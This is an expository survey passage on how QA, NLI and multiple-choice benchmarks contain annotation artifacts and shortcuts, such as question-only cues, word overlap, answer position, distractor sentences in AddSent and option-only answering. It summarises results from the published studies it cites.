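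- **Relevance:** The question should be about the topic of the paragraph. Otherwise, a system could spot unanswerable questions by their lack of shared words.
- **A plausible answer:** The paragraph should contain something of the type the question asks for. If a question asks which company was founded in 1992, the paragraph should mention a company, or a system could reject the question just by checking for one.

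For example, one paragraph describes several conservation laws and says that the later ones met little opposition. A worker asked, "Which laws faced significant opposition?" A careless reader might answer "later laws". The workers could also see SQuAD's original questions about the same paragraph, which encouraged them to write in a similar style.

In a sample of 100 of the new questions, 21% swapped a name, number or date for another, 20% used an antonym, and only 9% added or removed a negation. Swapping names or dates should leave few cues in the question. For example, one paragraph gives a sea-level projection from the "Third Assessment Report", and the question asks about the fourth. A reader who hasn't seen the paragraph can't tell that this question has no answer.

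Some cues remain, however. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, trained BERT to predict from the question alone whether the paragraph answers it. BERT was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% for guessing and 94.1% for a leading model that also read the paragraph. BERT therefore achieved about 29% of the leading model's improvement over guessing. Asai and Choi were somewhat surprised that the question-only score was so low, and suggest that the workers had made answerable and unanswerable questions look alike.

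The low score for SQuAD 2.0 shows that writing examples to fit a given label doesn't always produce cues as strong as SNLI's. Careful instructions and the task itself may both be part of the reason. SNLI's workers had to write a whole sentence, while someone writing an unanswerable question can start from an answerable one and change one detail.

Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues argue in *Natural Questions* that a system can identify questions written to be unanswerable "with little reasoning". The 63.0% from questions alone supports this only weakly, but the 94.1% with the paragraph fits it better. A model that can compare the question with the paragraph may only need to notice that a name or date doesn't match.

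### Questions written before anyone has seen the answer

Natural Questions and TyDi QA are designed to prevent priming, people's tendency to reuse the words and grammar of a text they have just read.

Natural Questions consists of Google searches of at least eight words that several users made within a short time. As with BoolQ, an annotator sees a question and a Wikipedia page from the first five search results. The annotator selects a paragraph or other block of the page that answers the question and, if possible, a shorter answer within it. About half the questions have no such block on the page. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept these questions because they regard deciding whether to answer as a core part of the task.

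In *TYDI QA*, Clark, Choi and colleagues collected questions in 11 languages from people rather than from search logs. Each person read the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and wrote a question that they wanted answered and that the snippet did not answer. The question could be on almost any subject, so someone who read "Apple is a fruit" might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. A Google search then found a Wikipedia article for each question, and annotators looked for the answer there.

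The method appears to reduce priming. On average, an English question in TyDi QA shares 0.38 words with the 200 characters around the answer, not counting very common words. The average is 1.52 for XQuAD, which takes its questions from SQuAD, and 0.91 for MLQA, whose questions resemble SQuAD's. The window is the same size for all three datasets, so differences in passage length do not distort the comparison.

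However, less priming does not mean fewer cues in the question. Asai and Choi ran their answerability test on both datasets and on SQuAD 2.0.

| Dataset | Majority baseline | Question only | Full input | Gain from question | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.9% | 72.7% | 82.5% | 13.8 | 58% |
| TyDi QA | 58.2% | 70.2% | 79.4% | 12.0 | 57% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% | 94.1% | 13.0 | 29% |

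The gains over the baseline are almost the same in all three datasets, so the cautious conclusion is that information-seeking questions contain about as many cues to answerability as SQuAD 2.0's questions. That is still more than one would expect from the usual argument for information-seeking questions. The shares suggest that real questions contain about twice as many cues as deliberately unanswerable ones, but the shares differ mainly because the full model does so much better on SQuAD 2.0. On Natural Questions, two annotators agree only 78.9% of the time about whether the page answers a question, so a model has much less room to improve.

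The cues seem to be different, though. Asai and Choi read 50 examples from Natural Questions that both the question-only model and the full model had classified correctly. About a third were too vague or not really questions, such as "history of 1st world war in Bangla language". Another 13% contained phrases like "which of the following", which make no sense without a list of options. A further 14% required complex reasoning, often to produce a list, as in "top 10 air defense systems in the world".

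Only some of these cues are clearly annotation artifacts. A vague search has no definite answer on any page, so its vagueness is a relevant cue for a model to use. The top-10 question does have an answer, but annotators often marked such questions as unanswerable because no single paragraph contained the whole answer, so that cue comes from the labelling rules.

Further results support this reading. Asai and Choi sorted 450 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions by cause and found that 38% were badly formed. The question-only model misclassified 8.5% of these, compared with 33.9% of the sensible factual questions for which the search had found the wrong page. It was therefore much better at recognising bad questions than at predicting what a page would contain.

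Predicting whether a question is answerable is also only part of the task. The model in this test never had to produce an answer, and the wording of a question can indicate whether an answer exists without indicating what it is.

Asai and Choi also asked why these datasets are harder for models than SQuAD. A page in Natural Questions has 131 paragraphs on average, while SQuAD supplies one. When they gave a leading model the right paragraph and the answer type, its F1 for short answers rose from 57.4 to 68.3. A single human annotator scores 57.5 without this help. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the right paragraph and deciding whether to answer. A lower score on Natural Questions than on SQuAD doesn't by itself show that the questions in Natural Questions contain fewer cues.

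### The habits of individual writers

Some cues come from individual writers, whatever the format. Geva and colleagues showed that models can do much worse on OpenBookQA when the people who wrote the test questions contributed nothing to the training set. They also found that BERT did better when its input included who had written each example, which suggests that writers have personal habits that help predict the answer.

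| Dataset | Without the writer's identity | With it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The improvement on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. BERT could also often identify the writer from the text. Its F1 scores for the five most productive writers on CommonsenseQA were between 0.76 and 0.91. On MultiNLI, its scores were below 0.5.

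By this measure, the two question answering datasets are more exposed than the NLI dataset. Their small size is again a likely reason, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. A small NLI dataset with such a dominant writer might have the same problem.

In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) studied which of the question writers' habits matter. They had 73 crowdworkers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, and recorded every keystroke and how long each question took. The instructions asked for difficult questions that nobody could answer from the question or passage alone. Even so, a model trained on similar data scored 42.4% without the passage and 59.5% without the question, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options.

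The team then measured signs that writers were saving effort. For example, they worked quickly, wrote little, entered the right answer as the first option, took it from the first or last sentence of the passage, copied the passage's wording, or reused their own. Writers who showed more of these signs tended to do worse on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers.

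Models that saw only part of the input did better on questions by the writers who took these shortcuts the most. Copying, repetition and putting the right answer first were better predictors than time or effort. Most of the measures also worked on 1,982 questions about texts from other sources.

Questions by these writers were also worse for training. Models trained on questions from the third of writers who ranked highest on a combined measure of the habits scored 83.4% on everyone else's questions. Models trained on the same number of questions by randomly chosen writers scored 86.9%. Scores dropped by a similar amount for most of the individual habits, but did not drop for repetition.

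The study is correlational, since nobody randomly assigned the habits to workers. A worker who copies from the passage may also be less skilled in other ways. Malaviya and colleagues could not predict when workers would take these shortcuts. Neither passage length nor the number of questions a worker had already written made a noticeable difference.

### Writing against a model

Another approach is to show writers whether a model labels their examples correctly. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method to build an NLI dataset of about 169,000 examples. Each worker read a short text and wrote a hypothesis to fit a given label. If a model predicted the label correctly, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten times in later ones. When the model was wrong, other workers checked the example. The test sets contain only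 examples that the model mislabeled and that passed this check.

This is a useful comparison with SNLI because the format and target labels are the same. Most obviously, a cue the model has already learned no longer helps the worker. If the model associates "nobody" with contradiction, a worker who needs to write a contradiction has a reason to avoid the word.

The model was BERT in the first round and a group of stronger RoBERTa models in the second. Nie and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on the new dataset alone, with and without the premises. It scored 71.3% with them and 51.0% without them in round 1, and 43.3% and 42.6% in round 2. Since guessing gives 33.3%, the model kept about 47% of its above-chance accuracy without the premises in round 1 and about 93% in round 2.

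The second share is high mostly because the full model did so badly. With just the hypothesis, RoBERTa beat guessing by only about 9 points in round 2, compared with about 35 points for the hypothesis-only model that Poliak and colleagues trained on SNLI. The near-tie in round 2 doesn't mean that the premise is unnecessary, because people confirmed the labels by reading both texts. Nor does it show that the full model ignored the premise, since two models can get the same score by being right on different examples.

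The full-input score is low partly because Round 2 contains only examples that a RoBERTa model had already misclassified, which puts another RoBERTa model at a disadvantage. When Nie and colleagues added SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER to the training data, the full-input score rose to 48.9%.

The near-tie means that a score of 43% on this test set is no evidence that a model can use the premise. The hypothesis-only score is still above chance, so writing examples to fool a model has not removed every cue. It may even create new ones, much as deleting SNLI's contradictions that contain "no" would make that word a cue for the other labels.

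Nie and colleagues also used some writers only for the test sets. RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 49.7% on their examples and 53.7% on the test sets as a whole. The habits of individual writers may explain this gap, though the test-only writers' examples may also have been harder.

Question writers can work against a model too. For *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues collected 36,000 questions about passages in this way, using three models of increasing strength. Training on these questions also helped models answer ordinary SQuAD questions, but less so when the writers had faced a stronger model. Questions written against a weaker model were still useful for training a stronger one. After training on questions written against BiDAF, a much weaker model, RoBERTa reached 39.9 F1 on questions that it could not answer after training on SQuAD. This was close to the 41.0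 it reached after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself.

Comparisons between separately collected datasets can mislead, because the writers, passages and instructions may all differ. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning crowdworkers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better than those trained on the other questions when tested on other adversarial datasets, but worse on a varied set of datasets from other sources.

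## Which shortcuts work when a model sees both question and passage?

On SQuAD and similar datasets, a model can often find the answer by looking for a phrase of the right type near words from the question. Partial-input tests cannot detect this shortcut because it needs both the question and the passage. SQuAD's low question-only and passage-only scores therefore don't rule out extensive shallow matching. An NLI model can similarly compare words across two sentences without understanding either.

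One SQuAD paragraph describes how Nikola Tesla left Gospić for Prague in January 1880 with money from two uncles, arrived too late to enrol at the university, and attended lectures anyway. The paragraph mentions no other year, so a model could answer "What year did Tesla leave Gospić?" just by finding the only year in the passage.

A model given only the question can infer that the answer is a year, but it has to guess which one unless it has already learned about Tesla's life. Given only the paragraph, it has no basis for choosing "1880" over "Prague" or "Greek". Given both, it can answer by picking the year in the passage whenever the question asks for a year, even if it can't interpret the word "leave".

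The same rule gives "1880" for "What year did Tesla graduate from the university?", although he never enrolled. The original SQuAD cannot expose this mistake because every question has an answer in its passage.

Most experiments on these rules date from 2016 to 2020 and used models that were strong at the time. Their scores are outdated, but the datasets are still in use.

### An answer of the right type

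In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) studied 12 datasets. In one experiment, they gave models the whole passage but only the first few words of the question, which often reveal the type of answer. The table shows F1 scores on four span extraction datasets for BiDAF, a leading SQuAD model at the time.

| Dataset | Whole question | First four words | First two words | First word |
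|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.2 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| NewsQA | 56.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| TriviaQA | 49.3 | 25.0 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| QAngaroo | 49.3 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |

QAngaroo's questions are database entries with a blank, such as the country of citizenship of Henry VI of England. The first "word" of each question is the whole relation, here "country_of_citizenship", so BiDAF could apparently do almost as well without knowing whose citizenship the question was about.

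One word was rarely enough to answer a SQuAD question. Sugawara and colleagues also read 60 SQuAD questions, and their counts imply that about a fifth of the dataset's questions have only one candidate answer of the right type, so cases like the Tesla example occur but are not typical.

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, wrote a program that returns the first person named in the passage if the question begins with "who", the first date if it begins with "when", and the first location if it begins with "where". If the question begins with "what", the program returns the first organisation, event or work of art mentioned. It scored 35.9 F1 on Natural Questions, where BERT scored 73.5, and 30.0 on SQuAD 2.0, where BERT scored 75.6.

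These scores may overstate how well the rule works, because the datasets include unanswerable questions and the program presumably gets credit for those when it finds nothing of the right type. A cruder program that ignored the question and always returned the first person named in the passage still scored 26.7 on SQuAD 2.0.

### The most similar sentence

If the Tesla paragraph mentioned a second year, a model could choose the one closer to "leave" and "Gospić". Sugawara and colleagues measured how often this would help by finding the sentence that shares the most words with each question, ignoring very common words. On SQuAD, that sentence contained the answer 76.3% of the time. The average passage has 5.2 sentences, so a randomly chosen sentence would contain the answer about a fifth of the time.

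On NewsQA, the sentence most similar to the question contained the answer 46.3% of the time, even though the articles average 30 sentences. NewsQA's question writers had seen only a headline and summary, so word overlap can be useful even when question writers didn't copy from the passage.

BiDAF scored 80.6 F1 on SQuAD questions whose answers were in the passage sentence most similar to the question, and 66.4 on the others. Deleting the rest of the passage raised its score on the first group to 82.8.

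The team then removed every question whose answer was in the most similar sentence of the passage, or that BiDAF could answer at least partly from the question's first two words. This left 15.7% of SQuAD, on which BiDAF's F1 was 45.2. Some of this drop was inevitable because the filter removed questions on which the same model had already succeeded. A manual check is more convincing because the annotators did not know which questions the filter had removed. They judged that matching words was enough to answer 59% of the valid questions in a sample of the removed questions, compared with 22% in a sample of the remaining ones.

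Researchers had seen a similar problem in CNN/Daily Mail, a news dataset whose fill-in-the-blank questions come from the articles' bullet points. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) used simple systems to reach 73.6% accuracy on the CNN part and 76.6% on the Daily Mail part. These scores were 7 to 10 points above the previous best results, and the researchers considered them close to the highest possible.

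An example in *A Study of the Tasks and Models in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) shows why simple systems can do well. The question is "producer ___ will not press charges against ent212, his lawyer says", where "ent212" stands for a person's name. The article's first sentence repeats most of these words, and the second mentions "producer ent193". A system can choose ent193 because that name comes after "producer", without working out who did what to whom.

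*Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (2017) built a competitive question answering system around a simple rule, which looks for an answer of the expected type near words from the question. The network needed only information about which passage words also occur in the question and some way to model how words combine. This shows that a good score didn't require much more than the rule, though it doesn't prove that more complex models used it.

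### Where the answer is in the passage

A model can also learn where answers usually are. About a third of SQuAD's questions have their answer in the first sentence of the passage. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained BERT on only those questions and compared it with BERT trained on a random sample of the same size. On SQuAD's normal development set, the first model scored 37.48 F1 and the second 85.06.

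The model trained on questions answered in the passage's first sentence learned to pick answers from that sentence even when they were elsewhere. It scored 85.81 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.12 when it was not. Shuffling the sentences of the training passages raised its overall score to 81.90, so the model could learn a lot from these questions once the position of the answers varied.

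Ko and colleagues also found a way to keep the original passages. During training, they combined the model's prediction with a guess based only on how often each sentence position contains the answer, so the model gained little from learning those positions. They removed this guess for testing, and BERT reached 81.64.

But the experiment doesn't show that models trained normally rely on position. BERT trained on all of SQuAD scored 88.68 when the answer was in the first sentence and 88.61 when it wasn't. Answer positions in the original training set vary enough to prevent reliance on this shortcut, at least for BERT. The shortcut could matter more in a dataset of news articles or summaries if nearly all the answers came early.

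### Questions cut to a word or two

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed words from SQuAD questions for as long as the model kept giving the same answer. They left the passage unchanged. At each step, they estimated the importance of every word as

importance = confidence with the word − confidence without it

and removed one of the least important words. They tried several orders of removal to find the shortest question that worked.

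The questions shrank to an average of 2.27 words. In one example, a passage says that Tesla used John Jacob Astor's money to fund experiments in Colorado Springs. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Human F1 fell from 80.58 on the original questions to 31.72 on the shortened ones.

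In another example, the passage says where two American football teams practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asks about the Broncos. The procedure removed the word "Broncos" first. Nobody could then tell which team the question meant, but the model still chose the Broncos' practice site with about the same confidence.

The model may use more than two words of a normal question, since the procedure searches for the particular words that preserve an answer. In Sugawara and colleagues' experiment, BiDAF did badly when given only the first word. Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence, because training had not taught the model to assign low confidence to meaningless questions. When they trained it to be less certain about shortened questions, the average length needed to preserve an answer rose to 4.97 words, while F1 on normal questions went from 77.41 to 78.03. The model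 could therefore learn to depend on more of the question without losing accuracy.

### Sentences that resemble an answer

A more direct test is to add a sentence that a word-matching rule would choose by mistake. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this for 1,000 SQuAD questions. Their main method, AddSent, has four steps:

1. **Change the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
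2. **Choose a fake answer.** The program takes an answer of roughly the same type as the real one from a fixed list. Here it is "Central Park".
3. **Write a statement.** About 50 grammar rules combine the two: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Correct and check it.** Five crowdworkers each fix the sentence, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or that conflict with the right answer.

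AddSent then tries the approved versions on the model and adds the most damaging one to the end of the paragraph.

The right answer stays the same because the added sentence is about something else. One question about the Tesla paragraph is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" An added sentence might say that Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881. The person and the year are wrong, so the answer is still Prague. But the added sentence contains a city, and its wording is closer to the question than anything in the original paragraph. Jia and Liang checked 100 added sentences that had fooled one of the models and found only one that could count as answering the question. In that one, the program had changed "Muslim" to "Islamic", which left the meaning almost the same.

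Under AddSent, the average F1 of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5. Much of the human drop occurs because AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions, so an ordinary mistake on any one of them lowers the score.

Adding one approved sentence, chosen at random, gives a fairer comparison. People then scored 89.2, which is 3.4 points lower than on the original paragraphs, while the 16 models averaged 46.6, a drop of about 29 points.

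The errors also fit the explanation. Jia and Liang studied four models closely. When AddSent changed a model's answer from right to wrong, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. One of the models, an ensemble of BiDAF networks, was more likely to keep its right answer when the original paragraph repeated four consecutive words of the question. It also did better on short questions, probably because changing one word of a short question leaves fewer words in common between the question and the added sentence.

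Another method, AddAny, adds ten words that need not form a sentence. It starts with random common words and replaces them one at a time with other common words or words from the question, to make the model's answer as bad as possible. The average F1 of four models fell from 75.7 to 6.7. This drop is weaker evidence of a shortcut that helps on ordinary questions, because the method targets one particular model's weaknesses. Words chosen for one model usually lowered the others' scores much less.

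Training on such examples did not solve the problem. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with uncorrected AddSent sentences in its training data, and its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they put the misleading sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and avoid the usual fake answers.

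### Two-step questions with one-step answers

Designers tried to make shallow matching harder by writing questions that need facts from more than one text. HotpotQA has about 113,000 such questions. In its standard version, a model receives two paragraphs that should both be necessary, along with eight irrelevant ones.

For example, one question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. A reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that people used to call it the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so the first step is unnecessary.

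Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a BERT model that read each paragraph separately and so could not combine them. It scored 67.08 F1, while the best system on the public leaderboard had 69.76. (The two scores come from different parts of the dataset, so the comparison is approximate.)

People could skip a step too. On 200 questions of the kind in the bonobo example, readers scored 87.37 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.06 without one of the two necessary ones. The team then examined 100 of these questions to see what made them easy:

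| What the reader needs | Share |
|---|---|
| Both steps | 27% |
| One step, because the irrelevant paragraphs offer no real alternative | 35% |
| One step, because part of the question is redundant | 26% |
| One step, because the question never had two | 8% |
| Unclear, because the given answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

HotpotQA also includes questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first. The single-paragraph model did little better than chance on the comparison questions that clearly needed both paragraphs.

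Better irrelevant paragraphs should help with the 35%. When Min and colleagues chose paragraphs that their model wrongly predicted would contain the answer, its F1 fell to 46.84. After retraining on paragraphs chosen the same way, it recovered to 60.10, even though it still could not combine paragraphs. Using a very large number of paragraphs was not enough either, since the model scored 53.12 with 500 paragraphs from a Wikipedia search plus the necessary ones.

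Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found that 26 of 50 questions had a one-step shortcut to the answer. To test whether models used such shortcuts, they added documents that contained false information but left the correct answer unchanged. One question is about the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier had worked as an engineer. The answer is Mumbai, where Tata Consultancy Services is based. No irrelevant document mentions a headquarters, so a model can find the answer without using the information about the singer. Jiang and Bansal copied the company's document, replaced "Mumbai" with "Delhi", and gave the company an unrelated name. Anyone who had identified the right company could still ignore the copy.

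With four such copies, a strong model's exact-match accuracy fell from 42.32% to 26.67%, and nearly all of its new errors included text from a false document. When trained to mark the sentences that support its answer, the model lost less accuracy, falling from 43.12% to 34.00%. This suggests that the first version skipped the intended reasoning partly because its training never rewarded that reasoning.

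### Corrupted inputs and unfamiliar datasets

The experiments so far each target a particular rule. Sen and Saffari instead made broad changes to five datasets (SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA, Natural Questions, NewsQA and QuAC) and recorded how much BERT's scores fell. In QuAC, one person asks another a series of questions about an article. The versions they used of all five datasets include unanswerable questions.

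They first trained a model on each dataset and tested it on all five. The table shows F1.

| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

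On each dataset, the model trained on that dataset did best, by more than 11 points. Half of SQuAD 2.0's test questions are unanswerable, so a program that declined every question would score about 50. Sen and Saffari's inference that SQuAD is a relatively easy test is therefore doubtful, since they base it on models trained on other datasets scoring up to 53.5. QuAC's scores are low partly because the set-up removed the earlier questions in each conversation.

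Their analysis of word overlap is more informative because it separates answerable from unanswerable questions. More of the five models found the answer to an answerable question when it shared many words with the passage, but fewer recognised an unanswerable question when the overlap was high. The models seem to have treated overlap as a sign that an answer exists.

Next, they corrupted the data in three ways:

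- **Shuffled passages:** Putting the test sentences in random order lowered F1 from 75.6 to 70.5 on SQuAD and from 58.7 to 38.7 on TriviaQA, whose passages are much longer. Most SQuAD questions evidently don't depend on the order of the sentences. A person could probably answer many of them from a shuffled passage too, so this is a limit of the questions more than a fault in the model.
- **Shortened questions:** With only the first word of the question, BERT scored 50.3 on Natural Questions, compared with 73.5 for the whole question. On SQuAD, it scored 49.5 with no question at all. Sen and Saffari describe this as 65% of the normal score, but it is also about what a model would get by always declining to answer.
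- **Wrong training answers:** They replaced 90% of the answers in the training data with random stretches of the passage. On answerable questions, F1 fell from 78.5 to 32.1 on SQuAD and from 46.8 to zero on TriviaQA. They conclude that some SQuAD questions must be trivial. Another possibility is that the remaining 10%, which is still more than 8,000 correct examples, taught BERT a good deal.

They also changed the questions without removing anything. Adding a filler word such as "really" lowered F1 by about two to six points. Negating the question should usually change the answer, but models trained on four of the datasets still gave the original answer 48% to 94% of the time.

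The SQuAD model did so less than 3% of the time, but this doesn't necessarily show real understanding. In SQuAD 2.0's training set, 85% of the questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable, so the model could succeed by declining to answer whenever it saw a negation. Like "no" and "nobody" in SNLI, these words are an annotation artifact, probably because people were asked to write questions without answers.

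### How much do models rely on each shortcut?

A misleading sentence shows that a model can fall for a shortcut, but not how much the shortcut contributes to its normal score. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice*, estimated this by dividing SQuAD's validation questions into two groups, such as those whose answer is close to a question word and those whose answer is further away. They then compared a model's accuracy on the two groups. To allow for chance, they drew repeated samples from each group and calculated

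prediction bias = lower limit for the better group − upper limit for the worse group

or zero if the two ranges overlapped. They did this for seven features and set the dividing line for each where it made the gap largest. The table gives the results in percentage points, with SQuAD's human annotators for comparison.

| Feature | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large | Flan-T5-large | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
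| Length of the answer | 12.5 | 10.9 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Distance from answer to nearest question word | 8.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Keywords shared by question and answer | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Number of names of the type asked for | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Words shared by question and passage | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Answer's position relative to the question's subject | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
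| Sentence containing the answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Answer length has the largest effect on every model, but the human column shows that it affects people just as much, probably because it is harder to agree on where a long answer begins and ends. The distance to a question word clearly affects BERT but has almost no effect on people. The zeros for the answer's sentence agree with Ko and colleagues' finding that training on all of SQuAD does not produce a position bias.

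The gaps are much smaller than the drops that Jia and Liang caused, but the two results are compatible. When the answer is far from any question word, a model can still use the answer's type, its context or an actual understanding of the passage. A misleading sentence adds a competing answer that matches on several of these cues at once.

The larger RoBERTa model had a lower average bias than the smaller one, and Flan-T5, trained on more than 1,800 tasks including SQuAD, had an average bias close to the human level. T0 was also trained on many tasks, but not on SQuAD, and had a higher average bias than BERT, so broad training doesn't always remove a model's reliance on shortcuts.

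Mikula and colleagues also found that a model can improve on unfamiliar datasets without relying less on a shortcut. One training method meant to reduce BERT's bias toward answers close to question words raised F1 on Natural Questions by 7.5 points, but increased that bias by 1.1 points.

*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with ten models trained on SQuAD. It ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets and by how little they relied on five shortcuts, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

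Ranking the models by accuracy on TriviaQA gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how little they relied on shortcuts, with a τ above 0.8. The match was much weaker for SearchQA, a collection of quiz questions with search results (τ = 0.25), and for Natural Questions (τ = 0.09). It was stronger for SQuAD's own validation set (τ = 0.70) than for either of these. Accuracy on unfamiliar data can therefore be a worse guide to shortcut reliance than accuracy on familiar data. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten models, and nine of them had similar average reliance, between 3.6% and 5.2% of their accuracy.

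Some question answering datasets share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on individual datasets and measured how much it relied on the SQuAD shortcuts. Its average reliance was 3.2% after training on SQuAD, 15.3% after TriviaQA and 16.2% after SearchQA. Much of the TriviaQA effect may come from answer length. In a similar experiment by Mikula and colleagues, a model trained on TriviaQA, whose answers average two words, did far worse on SQuAD's longer answers.

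TriviaQA was thus the best of the five datasets for ranking models by their reliance on shortcuts, but one of the worst for training a model to avoid them. All ten models are much smaller than today's general-purpose language models, so the percentages may not apply to those.

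## How often can multiple-choice questions be answered from the options alone?

A model that sees only the answer options usually beats random guessing, sometimes by a wide margin. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the options without their questions. It chose the right option 39% of the time on MMLU, a set of questions from human exams in many subjects, and 87% on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most sensible continuation of a text. Both benchmarks have four options per question, so random guessing gives 25%.

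### How right and wrong options come to differ

Multiple-choice questions share the main problem of NLI, because whoever writes a wrong option knows it is wrong, just as someone writing a contradiction knows it is a contradiction. They are also the clearest case of the small output space to which Gardner and colleagues attribute most shortcuts. Each option is either right or wrong, so a model can learn from thousands of examples what wrong options tend to look like, even if no two questions in the dataset have the same answer.

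Length is one possible cue. A biology question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, asks which cell components bacteria lack. Nine options list three components each, and the correct one lists six.

In a chemistry question from the same benchmark, the correct answer is the "odd one out", the only option without a unit. The question asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Nine options are numbers with a unit, such as 2.3 J/K or −4.8 J/K, and the tenth is "0". The total change is zero because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains, but a model that knows no chemistry could choose "0" because it has no unit.

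The list can also help a model that has read the question. An easy mistake is to calculate the change for the gas alone:

Δ*S* = *nR* ln(*V*₂ / *V*₁) ≈ 0.5 × 8.314 × ln 2 ≈ 2.9 J/K

None of the ten options has this value, so a model that makes the mistake has a reason to try again.

One question like this does little harm, because the missing unit is a useful cue only if the option that stands out is right more often than chance across the dataset. This was apparently true of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Chandak and colleagues cite an analysis by Turner and Kurzeja, who found that picking the odd one out gave high accuracy without the questions. A new version of TruthfulQA, released afterwards, has only one wrong option per question, so there is no odd one out.

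### An early attempt to discourage cues

In 2019, Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues collected 2,801 commonsense questions for *CODAH*, each asking a model to choose among four sentence endings. Most of the question writers were computer science students, who earned extra credit when a BERT model got their question wrong. They earned the same credit again if a model trained on other people's questions got it wrong, so they had a reason to avoid patterns a model could learn.

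BERT still got 52.2% right from the endings alone, and GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, got 53.4%. With the full questions they scored 67.5% and 62.3%, so they kept about 64% and 76% of their above-chance accuracy when they saw only the endings. People scored 95.3%.

Chen and colleagues don't attribute all of this to artifacts. They argue that some endings are absurd whatever comes before them, such as one in which a football player celebrates by turning into a fish, and that ruling these out takes some common sense. That seems right, but a question with three absurd endings does not test whether a model can connect an ending to its beginning.

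### Guessing the missing question

BERT and GPT-1 had trained on CODAH's endings, but larger language models can answer some questions from the options alone after seeing a few examples in the prompt. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) showed this by testing four open models, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), Falcon, Mixtral and Phi-2, on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC (a set of school science questions). Each prompt contained 5 to 25 examples with their answers but without their questions, followed by the options for a new question.

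The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it got 58.5% right. Larger versions of Llama 2 did better than smaller ones.

In HellaSwag, unlike the other two datasets, people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so right and wrong answers may differ in style. To see how much a model could learn from such differences, Balepur and colleagues trained T5-Large, a smaller and older model, on the options alone. It scored 72.1% on HellaSwag but did only about as well as the majority baseline on ARC. The larger models' success on ARC is therefore probably due more to general knowledge than to wording patterns in the dataset, though a stronger model might have found patterns that T5 missed.

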